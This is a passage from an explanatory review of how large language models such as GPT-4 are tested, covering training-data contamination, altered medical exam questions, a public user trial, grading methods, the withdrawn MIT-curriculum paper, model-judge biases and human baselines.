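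Roberts and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale, using the March 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They collected 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the training cutoff and 1,378 from after it, and counted how often each one appeared on GitHub. They tested whether the models did better on problems with more copies, after allowing for the site's difficulty ratings. This design is stronger than a plain before-and-after comparison because, if the most-copied problems were just easier, the link between copies and success should have continued after the cutoff.

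On problems from before the training cutoff, GPT-4's odds of passing a test rose by 4.5% (95% interval 3.9 to 5.1) with each step up a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions. On problems from after the cutoff, the estimated increase was zero (−1.4 to 1.4). For GPT-3.5, the estimates were 2.5% before the cutoff and 1.4% after, with overlapping intervals, so its results don't establish a change.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 had seen some of the problems, but the measured effect is small. A 4.5% rise in the odds moves a pass rate of 50% to about 51%. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats related tests of the same program as independent. When the researchers tested GPT-4's memory directly by asking for a problem's title or subject tags, it did no better on problems with more copies.

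The results look more dramatic on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, where GPT-4 solved some of the older puzzles but none of the 72 newer ones in the analysis. People normally solve these puzzles by writing a program, but the researchers asked the models for the answer alone, so many of the correct answers to older puzzles likely came from memory. GPT-4 might still have been able to write working programs for the newer puzzles. Because it solved none of them, the analysis also can't separate the effect of exposure from that of difficulty.

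Newer problems can also differ in ways that difficulty ratings don't measure. On Codeforces, the typical input in the tests shown with each problem grew from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that some unmeasured change might explain part of their findings. Ravaut and colleagues also mention an exception to the pattern, a study of coding tasks in which models sometimes did better on material from after their cutoff.

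### Newly written twins of an old test

Another approach is to write new questions that closely match an old test. GSM8K is a public set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, from writers who weren't allowed to use chatbots. They matched the two sets by the estimated number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers, and had a second person solve each new problem without seeing the intended answer.

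The researchers then checked whether people could tell the sets apart. When 19 people looked for the one new problem among five, they found it 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 others solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. The new set was therefore probably not much harder, although 14 people are too few to rule out a small difference.

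The table gives each model's score on GSM8K minus its score on GSM1k, in percentage points, so a positive number means the model did worse on the new problems. The standard prompt used worked examples from GSM8K, and the alternative prompt used examples from elsewhere.

| Model | Gap with standard prompt | Gap with alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 2.3 |
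| Phi-3-medium-128k | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.9 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 scored 91.1% on the old problems and 92.3% on the new ones. Given the size of the two tests, a real drop of more than about one point is unlikely. A small open model had the largest gap, eight points.

Harder new problems can't easily explain that gap, because they should have lowered other models' scores too. Llama-2-70B, which got just over half of the problems right, scored almost the same on both sets. But some gaps shrank or disappeared when the prompt changed, so a gap measured with one prompt isn't a reliable estimate of a model's contamination. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a model may have adapted to GSM8K's style without memorising its questions, and that comparing scores can't distinguish these causes. It proposes checking whether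 a simple program can use surface features such as length to tell the two sets apart.

GPT-4's result doesn't show that it never saw GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues think the strongest models may have seen some of the problems but learned enough arithmetic to solve new ones anyway. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. If they are right, contamination doesn't always raise a model's score much.

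To test commercial models, the researchers had to send the new GSM1k problems to the companies that run those models. They believed that providers don't usually train on data sent through an API, but held back a few problems in case some did. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so newer models may have been trained on its problems too.

### Medical questions with the right answer removed

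Altering an old question takes less work than writing a new one, but the change may make the question harder. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this new answer was correct for 68 of them. The researchers argued that a model that reasoned through the original questions should do equally well on the altered ones.

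All six models did worse. Two models built to reason at length dropped least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. GPT-4o's drop is uncertain because the paper reports it as 18 questions (26 points) in the text and 25 questions (37 points) in the table. The published intervals also seem to come from a different set of questions, since every limit is a multiple of 1/74 and the test had 68 questions.

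Bedi and colleagues interpreted the drops as a sign that the models relied on familiar patterns. But students also find such questions harder. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite a classroom study in which average scores fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer. To choose it, a test-taker has to be confident that every other option is wrong, and one of them may look good enough. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models often pick the option that seems least wrong. The medical study would have been much more informative if doctors had answered the altered questions too.

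Tam and colleagues made the same change to questions from MMLU and found that the scores of 28 models fell by roughly 30% to 50% of their original values. Scores hardly changed when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option. They then trained a small Llama model on examples of the format. Its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where "none of the above" was correct, but barely changed on ordinary questions. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the format had caused much of the original drop.

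However, the training lowered the Llama model's score from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where "none of the above" was wrong, so the model had partly just learned to choose that option more often. In the medical study, "none of the other answers" was correct in every altered question, so a model that always picked it would have scored 100%. The all-prime test of GPT-4 has the same weakness.

The altered questions show that a high MedQA score can depend heavily on the form of the question, so there is good reason to distrust it as a measure of clinical reasoning. These results don't establish how much of the score came from memorised answers.

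### From passing an exam to doing the job

*Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability a study draws conclusions about. A medical exam covers a small part of what a doctor has to know, and its written cases lay out the relevant facts, whereas a real patient may leave out the most important symptom. Anyone who claims that ChatGPT could work as a doctor because it passed a licensing exam is assuming that its exam performance carries over to the rest of medical knowledge and to real patients.

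The assumption is more reasonable for people, because medical students who can pass have usually also learned to question and examine patients. A language model can learn the facts without those skills, so a pass is much weaker evidence about a model's other abilities than about a person's. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this, but their claim that exams designed for people "tell us almost nothing" when a model takes them goes too far, since a model that got half the questions on drug doses wrong would clearly be unsafe to rely on for doses.

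Exam questions can also misrepresent a narrower skill. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

Few early medical studies tested models under conditions close to real care. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5% used data from the care of real patients. The most common task, in 44.5% of studies, was showing medical knowledge, for example by answering licensing exam questions. According to Inside Precision Medicine, the researchers repeated an earlier comparison of such testing to certifying a car as roadworthy by multiple-choice questionnaire. Just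 3.3% of studies tested conversation, and about one study each tested writing prescriptions and assigning billing codes.

### When members of the public used the models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Britain that compared exam questions, written cases and conversations with real users. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they normally used at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website.

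Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models without a human user. The table shows how the models did alone and how often they mentioned at least one relevant condition when a participant asked the questions.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Right level of care, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned to participant |
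|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Whichever model they used, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

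In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary details. Participants also had trouble picking out the good suggestions, because only 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were relevant. Two participants gave the model very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

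Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Exam scores were largely unrelated to users' results. This lack of a relationship is weaker evidence than the gap between exam scores and users' results, because some scenarios had only six or ten matching questions, which made their exam scores very imprecise.

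Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient didn't solve the problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

The trial is strong evidence that a model's medical knowledge doesn't automatically reach the person using it. Participants were reading about imaginary illnesses, though, so people who are really ill might get different results. The trial also used 2024 models through the API, so its results don't describe today's ChatGPT. The comparison of how well models and people named conditions may be slightly unfair, because one correct name was enough for a mark. That favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

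Users did not cause all of the gap, since the models alone chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average, even when given every detail. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025) likewise contrasts high exam scores with limited performance in simulated cases and in recommendations for real emergency patients.

### How benchmark makers choose their questions

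Tests built for language models often have the same problem. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks (standard test sets) from leading computer science conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 42.6% reused material from existing benchmarks. 12.3% relied only on convenience sampling (taking whatever questions are easy to get), and another 27.0% combined it with other methods. Only 17.1% drew any of their questions at random from a defined range of tasks.

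Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. The review's figures are approximate because pairs of experts who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out medical journals, where many of the ChatGPT exam studies appeared.

### The case for exams as a first test

Exams are a fair first test if the researcher makes a narrow claim. They cost little to run, cover a wide syllabus, and have answer keys that experts have checked. A poor score can show that a model lacks necessary knowledge before anyone tries it on patients. "GPT-4 answered 80% of the text-only questions on this exam" is a good finding, and nothing in the trial contradicts it.

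Bean and colleagues call GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, despite likely contamination. They object mainly when people treat a score on it as a measure of general logical reasoning. But contamination still matters for a narrow claim, unless the researcher means to describe only the model's performance on the test's own questions.

A broader claim needs results from several kinds of test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks from psychology. *Convergent validity* means that different tests of the same ability give related results, and *discriminant validity* means that those results are less closely related to tests of other abilities. In the simplest model of this kind, each score depends on a hidden ability and an error:

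score on test *j* = *λ*ⱼ × ability + errorⱼ

*λ*ⱼ is how strongly test *j* depends on the ability. With a single exam, nobody can separate the ability from the peculiarities of that exam. With a licensing exam, a set of written cases and a trial with users together, evaluators could judge much better whether a model can give medical advice.

Exams are also becoming less useful for comparing leading models. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), GPT-5 and three competing models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam, with no significant differences between them. Such an exam can still identify a weak model, but it can't show which of the leading models would be best for patients.

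### What a paper should disclose about its questions

Most of the facts that readers need take only a few lines to report.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Source | A past exam, a commercial question bank and a set of hospital records test different things. |
| Date | Readers can compare the date when the questions first appeared with the model's training cutoff. |
| Public availability | Questions behind a paywall are less likely to be in the training data than questions posted online with their answers. |
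| Sampling | A random sample supports a claim about the whole question bank, but a hand-picked one may not. |
| Exclusions | Removing questions with pictures, for example, limits the claim to text. |
| Population | Readers need to know which larger set of questions or real tasks the items are meant to represent. |

Roberts and colleagues set a good example by listing each kind of Codeforces problem they dropped, including those without an English version and those that required a live exchange with the site's server. Researchers who used the chat interface should also say whether they opted out of having their conversations used for training, because this affects whether later studies can safely reuse the questions.

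If test questions were published after a model's training cutoff, that is good evidence that the model had not seen them. It is not proof, because OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. The model could have seen questions published before the cutoff, but the date alone does not show that it did.

Full disclosure can also make a test less reliable, because later models can train on the published questions. Keeping the questions private protects the test, but Roberts and colleagues warn that it makes the work harder for others to check. They recommend releasing new questions in stages. A researcher with a single exam can publish most of the questions and hold back a random sample, so that a later team can compare a new model's scores on the two parts.

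## How answers were graded

A score can be wrong if the marking is wrong, even when the questions are well chosen and the model has never seen them. Studies of ChatGPT and GPT-4 use four kinds of grader. An *exact-match rule* accepts a reply only if its text is identical to the answer key. An *answer-extraction program* searches the reply for the final answer and compares that with the key. *Human raters* read the reply, usually with a *rubric* (written instructions for awarding marks). A *model judge* is a language model that grades another model's reply.

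### One answer, four graders

Suppose the question is how fast to run a drip that must deliver 1.5 litres of saline over 12 hours, and the answer key is "125 ml per hour". The model's answer is "The rate is 125 ml per hour. For a patient with heart failure, consider a slower rate, such as 80 ml per hour."

| Grader | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match rule | Wrong | The reply contains more than the key. |
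| Answer-extraction program | Wrong | The program takes the last number it finds, which is 80. |
| Human raters | Right, or half marks | One nurse accepts the answer. Another takes off half a mark for advice that the question didn't ask for. |
| Model judge | Right | The judge matches 125 ml to the key. If the rubric rewards thoroughness, the warning may even earn extra credit. |

If the model had replied "125 litres per hour", a program that compares only the numbers would have marked it correct, even though a nurse would have seen that the unit was wrong.

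Two error rates describe any grader that marks answers right or wrong. Let *p* be the share of answers that are really right, *b* the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and *a* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured score = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Rigid rules tend to reject a large share of right answers (a high *b*), which makes models look worse than they are. Lenient graders accept a large share of wrong answers (a high *a*), which helps weak models most because they give more of them. If a grader rejects 2% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, a model that answers 50% of questions correctly scores 59%, and one that answers 80% correctly scores 82%.

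### Programs that misread the answer

An extraction program that takes the first capital letter from A to D as the model's choice will read "A 45-year-old woman with these symptoms" as option A. Such errors can distort a comparison between models, because the program can read some models' answers more easily than others'. If two models are both right 80% of the time, but the program misses 10% of one model's right answers and 1% of the other's, their scores will be 72% and about 79%.

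Rigid marking exaggerated the effect of prompts in some of the studies that Hua and colleagues re-examined, and GPT-4 lost marks for working code when it added text around it. Extraction errors can be rare, however. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) collected 53,000 answers to mathematics questions from students in several African countries, and their rule-based grader failed on about 1% of them. The failure rate is probably higher for chatbots, because their explanations are harder to read than students' answers to short questions. Researchers can estimate their own program's error rate by counting the replies it couldn't read and checking a random sample of the rest by hand.

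### Refusals and answers that don't commit

Sometimes the reply contains no final answer to extract. Kung and colleagues' two scores for ChatGPT on the first part of the American medical licensing exam count the same 54 correct replies and 18 wrong ones, and differ only in whether the 47 indeterminate replies are in the denominator:

54 / (54 + 18) = 75.0%

54 / (54 + 18 + 47) = 45.4%

ChatGPT answered 45.4% of all the questions correctly, and 75.0% of those to which it gave a definite answer. Only the 45.4% can be compared with the exam's pass mark, because students get no marks for questions they leave unanswered. The 75.0% is more useful to a doctor who would consult another source whenever ChatGPT gave no definite answer.

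Excluding indeterminate replies from the score also rewards evasion. A model that answers only the ten easiest questions out of 100 and gets nine right would score 90%, ahead of a model that answers all 100 and gets 70 right. Papers can avoid this by reporting the numbers of correct, incorrect and indeterminate replies, so that readers can calculate the score with or without the indeterminate ones.

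### GPT-4's perfect score on the MIT curriculum

Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) reported a perfect score for GPT-4 in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, but the score depended heavily on how they graded the answers. They collected 4,550 questions from the problem sets and exams of 30 courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covering its degrees in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They tested GPT-4 on a random set of 288 questions without images and also used it to grade the answers.

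GPT-4 scored 90% with a plain prompt. The score rose to 93% with worked examples, 95% with step-by-step reasoning and 97% when the model criticised its own answers. It reached 100% when the prompts also told GPT-4 to answer as a particular expert.

The paper appeared on 15 June 2023. Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, came across it the next morning and published a critique within about a day. *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!*, by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2023), reproduced many of their findings and some of the original code.

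At least ten of the 288 questions couldn't be answered from the information given. One asked for a variation on "problem 2" without including problem 2. GPT-4 should therefore have scored at most 278 out of 288, or 96.5%. Its perfect score suggested that it was getting answers from somewhere else, that the grader was accepting wrong ones, or both. The students also found 14 duplicate questions.

The prompt was one place the model could find answers. The researchers' program searched the collection for questions similar to the one being tested and added them to the prompt, with their solutions, as worked examples. Many were almost identical to the test question, and some matched it word for word. Worked examples are legitimate help, but these could give the model the solution.

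GPT-4's grading also controlled the retries. For each question, the program took three experts in turn and tried up to three prompts with each. After every reply, GPT-4 compared the answer with the official solution, and the program moved on to the next expert as soon as GPT-4 accepted an answer. If all three prompts failed with an expert, the model got two more prompts to improve its answer, one of which described the previous answer as "incorrect". GPT-4 could therefore submit up to 15 answers to one question.

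About 16% of the test questions were multiple choice. On a question with four options, someone who guessed at random 15 times would be right at least once with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or about 99%. Retries also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, it has a 54% chance of accepting at least one of 15 wrong answers.

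*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) illustrates how much choosing among attempts can raise a score. On 98 open questions from a computer science course, GPT-4 scored 65.0% with a plain prompt and 66.3% when a majority vote combined several prompting methods. Taking the best result for each question raised the score to 89.6%. Unlike a majority vote, picking the best result requires an answer key, which someone using GPT-4 to find the answer doesn't have.

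At least one fault in the MIT code probably lowered GPT-4's score. The code swapped the plain prompt's two inputs, the question and the expert's name.

The students reran the plain-prompt test and began marking the answers by hand, with help from volunteers with PhD-level expertise. Of the first 96 answers, about 58% were correct and 32% incorrect, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* gives a figure of 62.5% for the rerun, perhaps from a different stage of the marking. Even if all the invalid and mostly correct answers counted as correct, the students' figure would be about 68%, far below the reported 90%. This estimate is preliminary because Chowdhuri and colleagues warned that they hadn't double-checked the marks. They also hadn't yet checked their rerun of the expert prompts, so it doesn't provide a corrected figure for the reported 100%.

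On 24 June, Iddo Drori, the author who had posted the paper, withdrew it. He said he withdrew it because the team had no permission to release the data or the model trained on them, and he did not mention the grading. Three co-authors, all MIT professors, issued a statement the same day. According to Wccftech's *no chatgpt 4 cant get an mit degree* (2023), they said that Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors and after hearing about problems that needed correcting.

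Their statement ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree," which goes further than the evidence. According to 新智元, Chowdhuri criticized the paper's method. He argued only that the paper hadn't shown that a language model could pass MIT's courses, not that it was impossible.

### Blinding, agreement and a reference standard

Human raters can be biased too, especially if they know which answers came from a machine. *Blinding* means hiding the source of each answer from the person who marks it. For *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), graders at ETH Zurich marked solutions from GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and students without knowing who had written them. The course required typeset solutions, so graders couldn't recognize the students' work by its handwriting.

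Blinding doesn't prevent bias from choices made before marking starts. In the Zurich study, a member of the teaching team asked each model for three responses to every exercise and submitted the best one. Students can also write several drafts, but they don't have a teacher to pick the best one for them.

A study should also have more than one rater and report how often they agree. Simple agreement can be misleading when nearly all the answers get the same mark, so researchers often use *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance:

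*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 90% of answers as correct. They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 90%, *κ* is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each had marked half the answers as correct, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a *κ* of 0.80.

High agreement between raters doesn't show that their marks are correct, because two raters can share a mistake. To check correctness, a study needs a *reference standard*, an answer established independently of the replies, such as a confirmed diagnosis, a clinical guideline or the verdict of a separate panel. Without one, the marks are informed opinions, which may be enough for judging a reply's kindness but are weak evidence that a dose is safe.

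### ChatGPT and physicians on Reddit

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) relied on expert opinion to grade answers. The researchers randomly drew 195 patient questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians volunteer answers. In December 2022 they put each question to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, in a new session. Three members of a team of five health professionals compared each ChatGPT reply with the physician's. The researchers had put the replies in random order and removed phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence".

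The raters preferred ChatGPT's reply to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 comparisons. They rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's replies good or very good, against 22.1% of the physicians', and 45.1% empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'.

ChatGPT's replies averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at physician replies longer than the median, the preference for ChatGPT fell from 78.6% to 71.4%, and for the longest quarter it fell to 62.0%. Even this last comparison didn't match the replies for length, because the longest quarter of physician replies began at about 62 words, and three quarters of ChatGPT's had at least 168.

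Longer replies may simply have been better, since they had room for more information. But one example in the paper suggests that something besides information affected the choice. When a patient had hit their head on a metal bar, all three raters preferred ChatGPT's reply overall, even though they gave the physician's list of warning signs a higher average mark for quality (4.67 against 4.33 out of 5). They had rated ChatGPT's reply far more empathetic.

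The study had other weaknesses, which its authors acknowledged. The raters were co-authors, and although they didn't see who had written each reply, they may have guessed from the style. They didn't score accuracy separately or check specifically for invented facts, though both could count towards the quality score. The result is fair evidence that health professionals preferred ChatGPT's replies to hurried ones from volunteers on a forum, but much weaker evidence that the medical content was more accurate.

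### How much the author's name matters

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, separated the effect of a reply's text from the effect of its stated author. Using 65 of the same questions, they showed 1,454 members of the public one reply each and told each participant that either a chatbot or a physician had written it, whether or not that was true. The table gives the average empathy ratings out of 5.

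| Stated author | ChatGPT's reply | Physician's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 2.33 |
| Physician | 3.65 | 2.58 |

Naming a physician as the author raised the rating by about 0.3 points, while using ChatGPT's text raised it by about one point. With truthful labels, ChatGPT's lead would have been 0.72 points, so an unblinded study would have understated how much people preferred its text.

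The size of the label's effect is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers dropped participants who misremembered the stated author, leaving 978 people who had read a reply labelled as a physician's but only 476 who had read one labelled as a chatbot's. If they dropped more people from one group than the other, the remaining groups may not be fully comparable.

Ruben and colleagues also asked trained students who didn't know the study's purpose to code the style of the replies. ChatGPT's replies contained more reassurance, more structure and more language that acknowledged the patient's feelings. The physicians' replies seemed much more hurried. Medical jargon was equally common in both. The differences in style help explain the empathy ratings, and most have little to do with whether the advice was right.

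Another study, *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, checked the facts in ChatGPT's and physicians' replies to difficult questions about medicines that health professionals had sent in. ChatGPT's replies contained factual errors three to eight times as often as the physicians'. These questions were harder than those on Reddit, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but the second shows why accuracy needs to be graded separately.

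### Length in later medical studies

Later studies keep finding that raters give longer answers higher marks. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, Gemini's English replies averaged 547 words, about twice as many as Claude's or GPT-4o's, and Gemini scored highest. Length accounted for about 56% of the variation in total scores. After adjustment for length, Gemini's average was 3.87, slightly below Claude's 3.94 and GPT-4o's 3.93. Length correlated strongly with marks for completeness (0.84) but only weakly with marks for accuracy (0.26).

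Such an adjustment can go too far, because a complete answer needs more words than an incomplete one. Longer answers also don't always score higher. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, a study of advice on hip replacement, longer answers generally got higher marks for accuracy, but GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4o with 20% fewer words. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* reports that longer replies from clinicians earned higher satisfaction, but length made no clear difference among AI replies, which were already nearly six times as long on average. Perhaps raters penalise answers that seem curt but stop caring about length once an answer seems full enough.

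A more detailed rubric can show strengths and weaknesses in a reply that a single mark for quality would hide. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* rates ten qualities separately. GPT-5's replies to health questions from Reddit met the standard in over 90% of ratings for seven of these qualities, but did less well on empathy, recognising uncertainty and giving references.

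### GPT-4 as a judge

Human marking is slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a language model to grade answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped to establish the practice. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, and had both people and GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, which *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes as comparable to how often people agreed with each other. But this result concerns preferences between chatbot answers, and provides little evidence of whether GPT-4 can mark a proof or a diagnosis.

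The same 2023 study also tested GPT-4 for three biases. To test whether **answer position** affected the judge's choice, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave two answers of similar quality, and checked whether the choice changed when the answers were swapped. All the judges, including GPT-4, had a strong position bias, and most favoured the first answer. Answers of similar quality are the hardest to rank, so this test shows the bias at its worst. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which reanalysed the MT-Bench judgements, found that position mattered less for GPT-4 than for the other judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that the bias was about as large in human judges as in GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4.

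To test for length bias, researchers padded 23 answers that contained a numbered list by repeating the list in other words. GPT-4 favored the padded answers much less often than the other judges did. But in the debating study, where models argued for an answer in about 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4 Turbo as judge gave longer arguments more wins, even over shorter and more truthful ones. In the MT-Bench data, human judges also chose longer answers more often, but the stronger chatbots wrote longer answers, so some of that preference was probably deserved.

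The evidence that a judge favours its own style was weaker. The 2023 study had too little data to tell whether GPT-4 favoured its own answers. *InspectorRAGet* found a slight preference, compared with human experts. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives typical ranges of 5–15% for position bias, 10–20% for length bias and 10–25% for bias towards a judge's own model family. These are rough figures from earlier work, and a particular judge may fall outside them.

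### Newer judges and better protocols

Later evidence shows the biases differ between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether judges preferred answers that had been lengthened. On a scale where 0 means no preference, two Gemini models and Llama favoured the longer versions by 0.24 to 0.44. Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04). When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A correction that assumes every judge prefers long answers would therefore make some judges worse.

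Better protocols helped some judge models more than others. On MT-Bench, the most effective protocol raised Claude's accuracy by 11.5 points and Llama's by 4.5. GPT-4o's gains were too small to distinguish from chance, though the test could reliably detect only improvements of about 4 or 5 points.

The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the answers in both orders, but this can make the judge less accurate. On LLMBar, a test that includes pairs meant to mislead a judge, swapping the order lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.1 points and that of two other judges by about 7. This may be because a judge that changes its verdict produces a tie, which counts as a failure when one answer is definitely better. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes position bias as relatively easy to fix by reordering, which now looks too optimistic. Asking the judge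 to reason first worked best for GPT-4o on LLMBar, but its accuracy was still only 76.4%.

*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found all three biases in judges that handle images as well as text, and length affected them more than position did. Another remedy is to use a panel of judges. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which combining several models reduced their individual biases. But a panel can't remove a bias that all its members share, so it works best with models from different developers.

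### Is a model judge fairer than a rigid rule?

For many exam questions, a good judge grades more accurately than an exact-match rule. It recognises "one hundred and twenty-five millilitres an hour" as the right answer, for example, where an exact-match rule would mark it wrong. Hua and colleagues' results are strong evidence that a judge can remove errors that have nothing to do with a model's knowledge. Most of the biases above come from a harder task, in which the judge has to choose between two answers without a key. Length and style should affect the mark less when the judge only has to check whether a reply gives the same diagnosis as the key.

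An answer key isn't enough to make a model a reliable judge. In the MIT study, GPT-4 had the official solutions and still marked answers correct on questions that nobody could have solved. Model judges may also be overconfident, as GPT-4 Turbo consistently was in the debating study, where people were underconfident.

The practical solution is to have people mark a random sample of the same replies without seeing the judge's marks, as the MIT students recommended. This gives estimates of *a* and *b*, and the earlier formula can then be turned round to correct the score:

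*p* = (measured score − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

With the earlier error rates of 20% and 2%, a measured score of 59% becomes 0.39/0.78, or 50%. The sample has to contain enough wrong answers to estimate *a* well. If people check 100 replies from a model that is right 90% of the time, only about ten will be wrong, and one lenient mark among them would move *a* by ten points.

A program is still the better grader when the answer is a letter or number in a fixed format, because it costs little and anyone can rerun it. For open-ended advice, no answer key can cover every acceptable reply, so blinded experts are still better, provided they grade accuracy separately from style.

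### What to disclose about grading

A paper should include its rubric, with the rules for refusals, partial answers and replies the grading program couldn't read. It should also report how many attempts the model had at each question, and who or what chose the one that counted. If people graded the answers, the paper should state how many graders there were, their qualifications, whether they were also authors, whether they were blinded, and how often they agreed before discussing their differences.

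A paper that uses a model to grade answers should report that model's snapshot, settings and full prompt, as it should for the model under test. It should also report whether the judge was given the answer key and how its scores compared with those of human graders. If the judge is called through an alias rather than a fixed snapshot, an update can change the scores even when the answers stay the same.

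The most useful disclosure is every answer with its mark, because readers can then regrade them under a different rule. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), an early example, prints the whole exam in an appendix with ChatGPT's answers and the graders' remarks. The MIT paper's published material also helped readers check its work, and the students doubted its method within an hour and its data within two. Its withdrawal shows the limits of this advice, because exam questions often belong to somebody else. Researchers who can't publish the questions can still release the model's answers and marks where those don't reveal the exam, and let an independent grader check a sample against the originals.

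## Comparisons with people and with other systems

Even with sound grading, a score of 76% means little to most readers unless they know how people or other models did on the same test. The claim that a model is "better than humans" depends on both the model's score and a *human baseline*, the human results researchers compare it with. Either can be wrong on its own. In the best-known example, GPT-4's bar exam score has held up fairly well, but its ranking against people has not.

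### Where the 90th percentile came from

Many American states license lawyers through the Uniform Bar Exam, which has a maximum score of 400. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two longer legal writing tasks. OpenAI reported a score of 298 for GPT-4 and put it at about the 90th percentile. Its technical report gives sources for the percentiles on other exams, but none for this one.

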